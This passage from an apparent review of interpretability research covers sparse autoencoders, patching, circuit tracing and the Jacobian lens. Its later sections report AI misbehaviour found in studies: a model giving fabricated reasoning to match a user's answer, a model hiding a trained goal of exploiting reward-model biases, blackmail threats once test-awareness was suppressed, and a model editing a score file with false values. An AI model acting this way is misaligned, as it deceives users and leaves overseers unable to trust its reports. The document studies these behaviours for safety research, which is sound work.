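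Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but it does not show that the dictionary is complete or that its features match the network's own. Barez and colleagues list problems including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change when retrained from a different random start.

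### Activation patching

A label is a guess about what a feature does, and researchers test it by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies a pair of prompts that suits the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Oakland replaces Dallas, the answer is "Sacramento". One could measure the model's preference as its score for Austin minus its score for Sacramento.

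Suppose, with invented numbers, that this difference is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −3 on the Oakland prompt. A researcher copies one layer's activations at the city's name from the Dallas run into the Oakland run, and the difference rises from −3 to 2.6. The share of the gap that the patch has closed is

(2.6 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 0.8

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the information that separates Texas from California travels.

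The choice of prompts limits what the map can contain. Both prompts ask for a capital, so components that handle the word "capital" have similar activations in both runs, and patching them changes little even if the answer depends on them. If two routes would each produce the answer, both also look unimportant, because disabling either one leaves the output intact. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes operating in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated.

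These experiments still use behaviour as the final measure. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the usual contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour is misleading, because internal structure explains something only once researchers have confirmed its effect on what the system does. They add that careful behavioural studies, such as mapping where a model fails in unusual cases, can help identify the algorithm it uses. The case against relying on behavioural tests alone therefore does not justify abandoning them.

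### Tracing a computation from prompt to answer

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features present at one point in a model but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's researchers use a related tool called a transcoder, which takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output using a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

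Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version in which each feature can contribute to every later layer as well as its own. A transformer keeps a running list of activations at each position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths a(ℓ) and the predicted output ŷ(ℓ) of that layer's neurons are

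a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training again minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude uninteresting cases, the researchers chose prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%.

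Half is too low to explain a particular answer, so they correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add the leftover error at every point as an unexplained term and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, even if it computes that output differently, so the match does not confirm the mechanism.

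After these corrections, the direct effects between features are linear. The influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of s, and w(s→t) is the rate at which the input to t changes with it. This is gradient times input, the crude attribution method whose scores added up to 5 for an output of 3. In a linear system the scores do add up correctly.

The same function shows the drawback of the fix. For f = x₁x₂ + x₁ at (1, 2), holding x₂ fixed at 2 reduces the function to 3x₁. The scores are then 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but x₂ gets no credit for tripling the output. The method holds attention patterns fixed in the same way, so it accounts for the information that moves from one word to another, but not for why the model moved it.

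The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of features and their influences for one prompt. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital features both promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, alongside the two-step route through Texas.

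Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". These are strong results for one short prompt, because the interventions changed the answer as the graph predicted.

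Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even in these, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They later replicated and extended the work with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

### Right-looking answers with the wrong causes

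Two of Lindsey and colleagues' cases bear directly on the safety argument. In one, a user asked Claude for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423 and ended with multiplying by 5. The user mentioned having worked out the final answer by hand as 4. Claude wrote out a seemingly ordinary calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, but the graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning changed to reach the new one. Claude had apparently not done the calculation it showed the reader.

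The other case was a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers, and such programs have biases. Marks and colleagues' model had learned to exploit a list of those biases and not to disclose this when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues, whatever the topic. It was active only once in the same 100 texts outside the dialogue format.

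One listed bias favoured following a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the model adding such a rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. Another bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Most of the influence toward that answer came through pathways that did not depend on the bias features.

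The researchers already knew the hidden goal, and their transcoder's training data included the documents describing the biases. The experiment shows that a known goal can leave a readable trace, which is a weaker result than finding an unknown one. Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah, warn of a "very significant likelihood our present method would miss the important safety-relevant computation".

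### Reading activations as words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no learned dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how an activation changes what the model is disposed to say, now or later in the text. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by J, then converting the result to token scores as the model does with its final activations, gives a ranked list of words. This method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives like J.

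Every token in the vocabulary now has a direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In terms of superposition, the J-space is a small subset of the model's feature directions, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item's direction for another item's. The new item reached the model's top five candidate answers in 88% of trials. They also took a fuller representation of each item, recorded while the model was about to discuss it, and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping only the inside part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, which held about 93% of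 the variation.

The researchers built the lens from effects on output, so some connection with what the model reports is unsurprising. The effect on unspoken steps is more interesting. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model needs the idea of a spider, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. But when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was continuing a Spanish passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The swap affected only tasks such as naming the language or a famous author who wrote in it. Much of what a model does therefore happens outside the J-space, where this method cannot read it.

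Anthropic then used the lens to study whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but the lens detected "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

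This is probably the most direct evidence so far for Amodei's argument, because it suggests that good behaviour under test depended partly on recognising the test. But removing ideas like "fictional" also changes how a model understands a story, so the cause remains uncertain. Anthropic says only that test-awareness may have contributed.

A finding from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence. The model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the scores. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens output as the model typed the false values. The lens added evidence about the model's state, but it wasn't needed to find the edit, which anyone who checked the file could have seen.

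Outsiders have examined some of this work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. They wrote it after several rounds of discussion with an Anthropic researcher, during which the report changed, partly in response to their questions. Anthropic acknowledges that the lens identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and that nobody knows what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

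A further experiment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to keep interpretability separate from training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if interrupted mid-task and asked to reflect, but not on the task itself. The model then behaved less dishonestly on their evaluations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing those patterns largely undid the improvement, so they contributed to it. But developers who train a model this way will find honest-sounding words in the lens partly because they put them there, which makes the lens a less independent check on that model.

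### The objection that models are too complex to read

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, share mechanistic researchers' aim of making AI safer but think the research starts at the wrong level. They class AI models with systems such as the weather and the brain, in which enormous numbers of weak interactions produce patterns that are absent from the parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

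Their argument from size is more specific. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured the model's behaviour, they reason, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary can keep the general pattern, but it will drop the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

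They also cite past setbacks. Neurons that seemed to respond to one thing turned out to respond to several. One group found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months on how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the components they identified worked less well when its format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including one in which they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in the newsletter version of their essay that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, but in the version on the AI Frontiers website they wrote only that its researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders.

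They recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, as in representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks himself works on. They cite its use to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. They also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than their organisation.

### Replies to the objection

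Williams and colleagues defend the programme against the charge of reductionism. Biologists study mechanisms in cells, organs and whole ecosystems, and no one level is uniquely mechanistic. A researcher who explains a model through features spread over thousands of neurons is still describing a mechanism. But they also criticise the programme. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere, discusses "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single set of joints, and would judge each way of dividing it by its usefulness for a given purpose.

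Two months before the objection appeared, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had conceded that models' mechanisms are complex. They call this complexity their most consistent finding and say that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. They still defend working from the bottom up, arguing that thinking of the right hypothesis may be the hardest step. Simple tools can check whether a model represents honesty, for example, once somebody thinks of looking for it.

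Their example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They expected the model to improvise a rhyme when it reached the end of the second line, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before that line had begun. Altering those features changed how the line ended. They found such planning in about half the poems they investigated. They also accept that top-down methods are complementary and likely to keep making substantial contributions.

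The record is more mixed than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. They count saliency maps among the failures, but mechanistic researchers had set out to offer an alternative to these maps, and only some kinds of map failed the randomisation tests. Researchers spent months on Chinchilla, but Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one or two hours. That excludes the time needed to train the transcoder and confirm the result.

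Some of the disagreement has since narrowed. Researchers can use the Jacobian lens to read patterns across many neurons without tracing each connection, which is close to the level of analysis Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Barez and colleagues now list a "pragmatic" branch of the field alongside the goal of complete understanding.

The argument from size is the hardest to answer, and its force depends on what people want from an explanation. A kilobyte may be enough to explain why Claude said "Austin". But the safety case began with the complaint that explaining single decisions does not reveal a model's goals, and an attribution graph also covers only a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues moved from graphs to a general claim about the hidden-goal model only by checking one feature across 100 dialogues. To certify that a model has no dangerous goal, an auditor would need to rule one out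 everywhere in the model, including in the rare cases that a short description leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding nothing with their present methods should reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous only very modestly. If an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and uses a tool that never raises a false alarm but detects only 30% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to 7.2%. If the tool detected 95% of dangerous models, a clean result would lower it to about 0.6%.

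Amodei has said that Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that the field would find a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years of 2025, but he worried that powerful AI might arrive first.

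## The case that the two traditions are one field

Anthropic's attribution graphs score each connection by multiplying a feature's strength by a gradient. By 2017, researchers in explainable AI were applying the same calculation to pixels and had already criticized it. Some people conclude from such overlaps that the two traditions differ mainly in who belongs to them.

Saphra and Wiegreffe supply the historical case for treating the two traditions as one field. They argue that mechanistic researchers took up questions about language models that NLP academics had been studying for years. They say less about feature attribution, but there one can compare the two traditions' equations directly.

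### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical meanings of the word, which concern methods, from two cultural ones, which concern people.

In its narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations. The account of induction heads qualifies because it explains how attention heads work together to make a model continue ABABA with B. Giving a model test sentences and recording its answers doesn't qualify, and neither does noting which texts activate a neuron, because that establishes only a correlation. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The account of induction heads would fail that standard because it doesn't explain how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern.

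In its broad technical sense, "mechanistic interpretability" covers any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it makes a causal claim. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the drift toward this broader meaning may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. The first explicit definition, from Anthropic's team in 2021, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, but didn't specify which methods are acceptable.

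Under the narrow cultural meaning, research is mechanistic if it comes from the mechanistic community. Under the broad cultural meaning, the word takes in all interpretability research, especially on language models. The meanings often disagree about the same piece of work:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An NLP academic trains a probe for parts of speech | No | Yes | No | Yes |
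| An NLP academic patches activations to study gender bias | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A researcher from the alignment community labels autoencoder features without intervening | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An explainable AI academic applies LIME to a language model | No | No | No | Yes |

In their own history, Saphra and Wiegreffe use the narrow cultural meaning and sort papers by the lead authors' backgrounds. Lead authors with close ties to the ACL's interpretability community count as NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that some of the mechanistic papers meet neither technical definition, and that some authors don't call their own work mechanistic. Their rule also has no category for the explainable AI academic in the last row.

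A widely read 2022 guide by Neel Nanda shows how hard it was to separate the two traditions by method. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and cited its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to ROME, a 2022 paper on locating and editing facts in a language model, but he classed ROME itself as not mechanistic. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, said in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

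### Methods that NLP researchers already had

Probing is the clearest precedent. NLP researchers were training probes on language networks by 2016, but they soon found that without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. At about the same time, Adebayo and colleagues used randomisation tests to raise the same worry about heat maps. NLP researchers responded with better baselines, simpler probes, and interventions to check whether a model used the information a probe found.

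Mechanistic researchers later adopted linear probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe also class the sparse autoencoder as a kind of probe, used to find meaningful directions without predefined concepts. They argue that it has the usual weakness of probes, a lack of causal evidence.

The study of single neurons has a similar history. From 2017, NLP researchers reported neurons that tracked sentiment, syntax, bias or particular strings of words, and many checked their findings by intervening on the neurons. In 2020, both Olah's team, working on image models, and a pair of researchers from the NLP community described polysemantic neurons. Years before Hendrycks and Hiscott made a similar objection to mechanistic work, critics had complained that nobody could explain a large model as the sum of its neurons.

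NLP researchers were interested in sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, by 2018, five years before Anthropic's autoencoder paper. Barez and colleagues trace the idea back to 1996. They also liken circuit discovery to work from the early 1990s in which researchers extracted simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks.

Activation patching also has a precedent in NLP. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda says the earliest example he has seen is a study of gender bias. The study compared prompts such as "The nurse washed" and "The doctor washed", then replaced one component's activations to see how far that component accounted for the model's choice between "her" and "his". Saphra and Wiegreffe date the study to 2020, two years before ROME.

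NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were ignoring them. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had not engaged with about five years of relevant work. Others accused the newcomers of reinventing or rediscovering existing tools. The paper Belinkov criticised was about controlling language models through their representations, and was co-written by Hendrycks, who later attacked mechanistic interpretability as misguided. Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless present the complaint as part of the clash between NLP and mechanistic researchers, which shows how broadly "mechanistic" can be applied as a cultural label. Much of their evidence for the clash consists of social media posts, which show that several prominent academics were annoyed but not how widely others shared the feeling.

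Later work can have precedents and still contribute something new. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the mechanistic approach crucial and novel in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. Vision also dominated machine learning at the time. Papers at ICML 2020, one of the field's main conferences, cited the leading vision conference more than three times as often as any ACL conference. The charge of reinvention applies mainly to the newcomers' later work on language. Even there, the work on induction heads went beyond earlier catalogues of individual attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact.

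### Why academics took up the name

Many NLP researchers then started calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this mostly to incentives. Students need advisers, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech observed in 2024 that people about to start doctorates were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, had granted millions of dollars for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention free pizza, since student societies at elite universities discuss existential risk and interpretability over meals.

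Academics who called their work "mechanistic interpretability" signaled to this growing community that they wanted to join its conversation. They could do so without changing their methods, so the label became a poor guide to what a paper contained or why somebody wrote it. The two groups also kept some separate interests. NLP researchers were more likely to use linguistics and the theory of formal languages, while mechanistic researchers concentrated on circuits and tended to follow Anthropic's lead, as they did with sparse autoencoders.

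Saphra and Wiegreffe expect the common ground between the two traditions to last even if the alignment community loses interest in mechanistic work. Some researchers and money may leave, they write, but other researchers will probably continue because they want to understand the tools they use.

### Attribution patching step by step

This history is mostly about NLP. The link to explainable AI is clearer in attribution patching, a method Nanda worked on at Anthropic in early 2022 with the interpretability team, including Olah.

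Exact activation patching is slow because each patch needs its own run of the model. Nanda's example uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store and John gives the bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". Let m be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Patching copies one activation a from the clean run into the corrupted run, and its effect is

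effect = m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted)

Here m(a) is the result of the corrupted run when that activation has the value a. Over a short distance, a smooth curve stays close to its tangent. The effect is therefore roughly the slope at the corrupted value multiplied by the change in the activation:

effect ≈ m′(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

If a is a list of numbers, one does this for each number and adds the results. The backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope for every activation at once, so two forward passes (one for each prompt) and one backward pass are enough to estimate every possible patch. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

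The linear estimate is wrong when the curve bends. Take m(a) = a², with a corrupted value of 1 and a clean value of 3. Exact patching gives 9 − 1 = 8. The slope of a² is 2a, which is 2 at the corrupted value. Multiplying that slope by the change in a, which is also 2, gives an estimate of 4, half the true effect. The estimate is too low because it uses a slope of 2 throughout, while the actual slope rises to 6 at the clean value.

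Averaging the slope along the whole path corrects this:

(3 − 1) · ∫₀¹ 2(1 + 2α) dα = 2 · 4 = 8

This is the formula for integrated gradients, with an internal activation in place of a pixel and the corrupted value in place of the blank image. The linear estimate likewise becomes the gradient-times-input method if the baseline is zero and the gradient comes from the clean run.

Nanda found that the approximation was decent for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends it for generating hypotheses that researchers then check with exact patching or stricter tests. For this purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because a follow-up test would expose the false alarm. He also credits the older literature. His favourite method of this kind is integrated gradients,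 which he says transfers easily from a model's inputs to its internals.

### A 2017 repair for circuit discovery

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) then used these estimates to find whole circuits in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They scored every edge in a model (a connection from one component to a later one) and pruned the lowest-scoring edges. Averaged over their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than the slower automated methods based on exact patching.

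But a gradient can be zero even when a component is essential. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) explains that a fully activated neuron may have a local gradient close to zero, and that plain edge scores can therefore produce broken circuits with important steps missing. Sundararajan and colleagues had shown the same fault in 2017 with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The function works equally well as an example of an internal activation:

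| Metric and change in activation | Exact patch | Slope at corrupted value | Slope at clean value | Slope averaged along path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a², from 1 to 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − a), from 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, an activation that accounts for the entire output scores zero if the gradient comes from the clean run. Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used that gradient in their version of edge attribution patching and recognised that the calculation was essentially gradient times input. They also took the remedy from integrated gradients, which is to move the model's input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and average the gradients along the way. In tests on six tasks, they concluded that this method found more faithful circuits than plain edge attribution patching. A circuit is faithful in this sense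 if the model still does the task after researchers disable everything outside it.

But the new scores were not consistently closer to the results of exact patching. One possible reason is that moving the whole input changes many activations together, while exact patching changes one at a time. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, m = a × b, and both go from 1 in the corrupted run to 3 in the clean run. Patching a alone raises m from 1 to 3, an effect of 2, and patching b alone does the same. These effects add up to 4, but changing both raises m by 8, from 1 to 9. When both activations move together, the average slope for each is 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives each a score of 4, for a total of 8. Shapley values also give 4 and 4.

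The integrated scores are therefore worse at predicting a single patch in this example, but they account for the whole change, which may matter more to someone choosing a set of components to keep. Nanda warns about an extreme case in which a model needs two features at once, so patching either one alone into the corrupted run does nothing and both look irrelevant. Explainable AI researchers had already developed several ways to share credit between variables that act together, and circuit researchers need such methods too.

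Other fixes have followed. In the Google DeepMind paper *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching overlook important components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. The usual second-order term accounts for how quickly the slope changes. For a², it adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 to the linear estimate of 4, which gives the correct answer of 8. The same paper cites relevance patching, a 2025 method that uses layer-wise relevance propagation for circuit discovery. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used the propagation technique to find the source tag in the horse photographs.

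Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the mechanistic community has given up its early aim of setting itself apart from saliency maps and now uses gradient-based attribution as one of its tools. In this case the circuit researchers borrowed openly and cited the 2017 work.

### What circuits research added

A shared formula is not enough to show that the two traditions are one field. Statistics and physics share a lot of mathematics but are still considered separate fields.

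One difference is what gets scored. An attribution method for images can take the pixels as given, but a circuit researcher first has to decide what a model's meaningful parts are, and much of the mechanistic tradition consists of attempts to find them. Applying the formula to an arbitrary neuron would yield a correct number for something nobody can interpret. Even before the Circuits thread opened, though, this difference was not absolute. Nanda points to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier Distill article that applied attribution to hidden activations for their own sake.

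Another difference is where researchers intervene. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their suspicion by editing the picture, while Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones without changing the prompt. Changing an intermediate step can show how a model reaches an answer, which editing the input often cannot. But this difference doesn't separate the communities neatly, because NLP researchers had intervened on model internals before mechanistic researchers turned to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe also find that current mechanistic work rarely refers to causality.

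The most ambitious argument for a real difference concerns the goal of the research. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook, philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, describe explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy. Its researchers develop many methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match methods to situations. Kästner and Crook accept that this has worked well for particular purposes. LIME, for example, helps people choose between classifiers, and counterfactual explanations show applicants what would have changed a decision.

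Kästner and Crook deny that it can deliver safety. A safe system has to behave acceptably in situations nobody has tried, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Predicting what a system will do with new inputs therefore requires knowing how its parts work together, and they argue that a collection of separate explanations will not add up to that knowledge. They compare the methods to instruments in biology such as the EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity but can't reveal its structure. They add that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, which in their view requires this more general knowledge of how a system works.

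Their main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A heat map might have highlighted the label, but it would not have explained why the writing affected CLIP's answer more than the fruit did. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict in other cases.

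The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Finding those neurons explained one weakness of CLIP without a complete account of the model. A heat map that highlighted the paper label could also have shown a developer that something was wrong, as the heat maps of horses did.

Their case study has a similar limit. It examines the Distill team's work on curve detectors, a circuit with about 50,000 parameters in the first five layers of an image classifier. To test a rival explanation, that the neurons detect particular curved objects, the team showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The results, together with the hand-built copy of the circuit, are strong evidence about one part of the network. Kästner and Crook call the case a proof of principle and concede that such research may need far more time and labour than applying separate methods.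 The case does not establish that anyone can explain a whole modern language model, or that doing so would make it safe.

Kästner and Crook also weaken the case for two separate fields. They write that mechanistic interpretability is distinguished by its coordinated, systematic way of applying methods, "not the methods it uses." They count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, although its inventors present it as an alternative. On their account, a saliency map could contribute to a mechanistic investigation if researchers combined it with other evidence and tested the hypotheses it suggested. They urge explainable AI researchers to adopt the mechanistic approach, which makes the two traditions rival strategies in one field.

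### Merging and separation since 2025

Later surveys have mostly taken the same position. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI and note that probing now often counts as a mechanistic method. But they distinguish explaining why a system produced an output from understanding how it works inside, and they assign mechanistic research to the second task.

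In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) treats the mechanistic approach as a strategy for explainable AI. In his account, saliency and feature visualisation help researchers first break an image network into candidate parts. Researchers then have to use interventions to show that those parts do what they seem to do. Heat maps can therefore be a step towards a mechanistic explanation, but they are not enough on their own.

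Barez and colleagues' survey is better evidence of merging, because its authorship shows people working together rather than one scholar's classification of them. Its 27 authors come from universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and Tel Aviv, and from Anthropic, the nonprofit EleutherAI and several other organisations. They include Saphra and other researchers known for their NLP work. The survey describes previously scattered communities as having "increasingly converged" under the mechanistic name, and it includes 1980s neural network research in the field's history. Still, it discusses input attribution and mechanistic methods under separate headings. The convergence is much clearer between mechanistic and NLP researchers than between either group and developers of attribution methods.

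Workshop announcements show how quickly the label has widened. The organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) defined the subject as reverse-engineering the algorithms in neural networks, often by identifying circuits. Their panel already included Saphra, alongside Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. In August 2025 the organisers of the next workshop, at NeurIPS, invited work that uses networks' internal states to understand them. Later that month, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) announced an expanded scope, welcoming any work that improves our ability to understand models.

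In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for a third workshop at ICML in July 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended the NeurIPS workshop. They define the field as "the study of how neural networks function". An early paper on saliency maps could plausibly fit that definition, although Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude such work. The organisers wanted to encourage debate between pragmatic researchers, who judge methods by their usefulness, and ambitious ones, who want a complete understanding. Either side could include people from any of the older communities.

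Publishing habits have changed more slowly. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic researchers had begun to submit to the large machine-learning conferences, but not to specialised NLP venues with similar aims. Nanda had already conceded this on a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023. There are exceptions, such as the paper on attribution patching that Syed and colleagues published in the proceedings of the seventh BlackboxNLP workshop.

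Some organisers still contrast their work with explainable AI. *The first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, promises analyses that go beyond the after-the-fact explanations of traditional explainable AI. It also says that most interpretability research is moving to language models and leaving vision behind. This is a reversal, since mechanistic interpretability began with an image classifier. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised the workshop, which took place in 2025 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference.

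Kästner and Crook wrote in 2024 that academics were paying too little attention to mechanistic research from industry. A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that academia had still not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic". Rabiza complained in 2026 that work on explaining AI has largely ignored what philosophers and other researchers outside computing already know about explanation.

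## Tests of whether either tradition finds safety problems

Researchers can disagree about what to call a method and still measure whether it finds faults. They usually plant a fault in a model, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the fault is, and record whether the method helps the investigator find it. A useful method should reveal something the investigator didn't already know, and do so better than a simpler method.

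Few of the successes described so far meet both conditions. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to find a source tag that nobody had noticed, which meets the first condition. Lindsey and colleagues found a readable trace of a hidden goal, but they already knew what the goal was.

Planting a fault gives researchers a known answer to check against but makes the test somewhat artificial, because a fault planted by a short burst of extra training may leave clearer traces in a model than one that develops gradually.

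### Planted cues in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal an artificial cue to someone who didn't know about it. They added such cues to image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. The explanations were feature attribution, concept activation, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, and a ranking of training examples by their influence on a prediction.

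All three kinds were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can highlight the background without showing that the blur is what matters. Concept activation has a more basic problem, because users must think of a concept before they can test it. The source tag in the horse pictures was unusually easy to detect because it was a visible object, always in the same corner.

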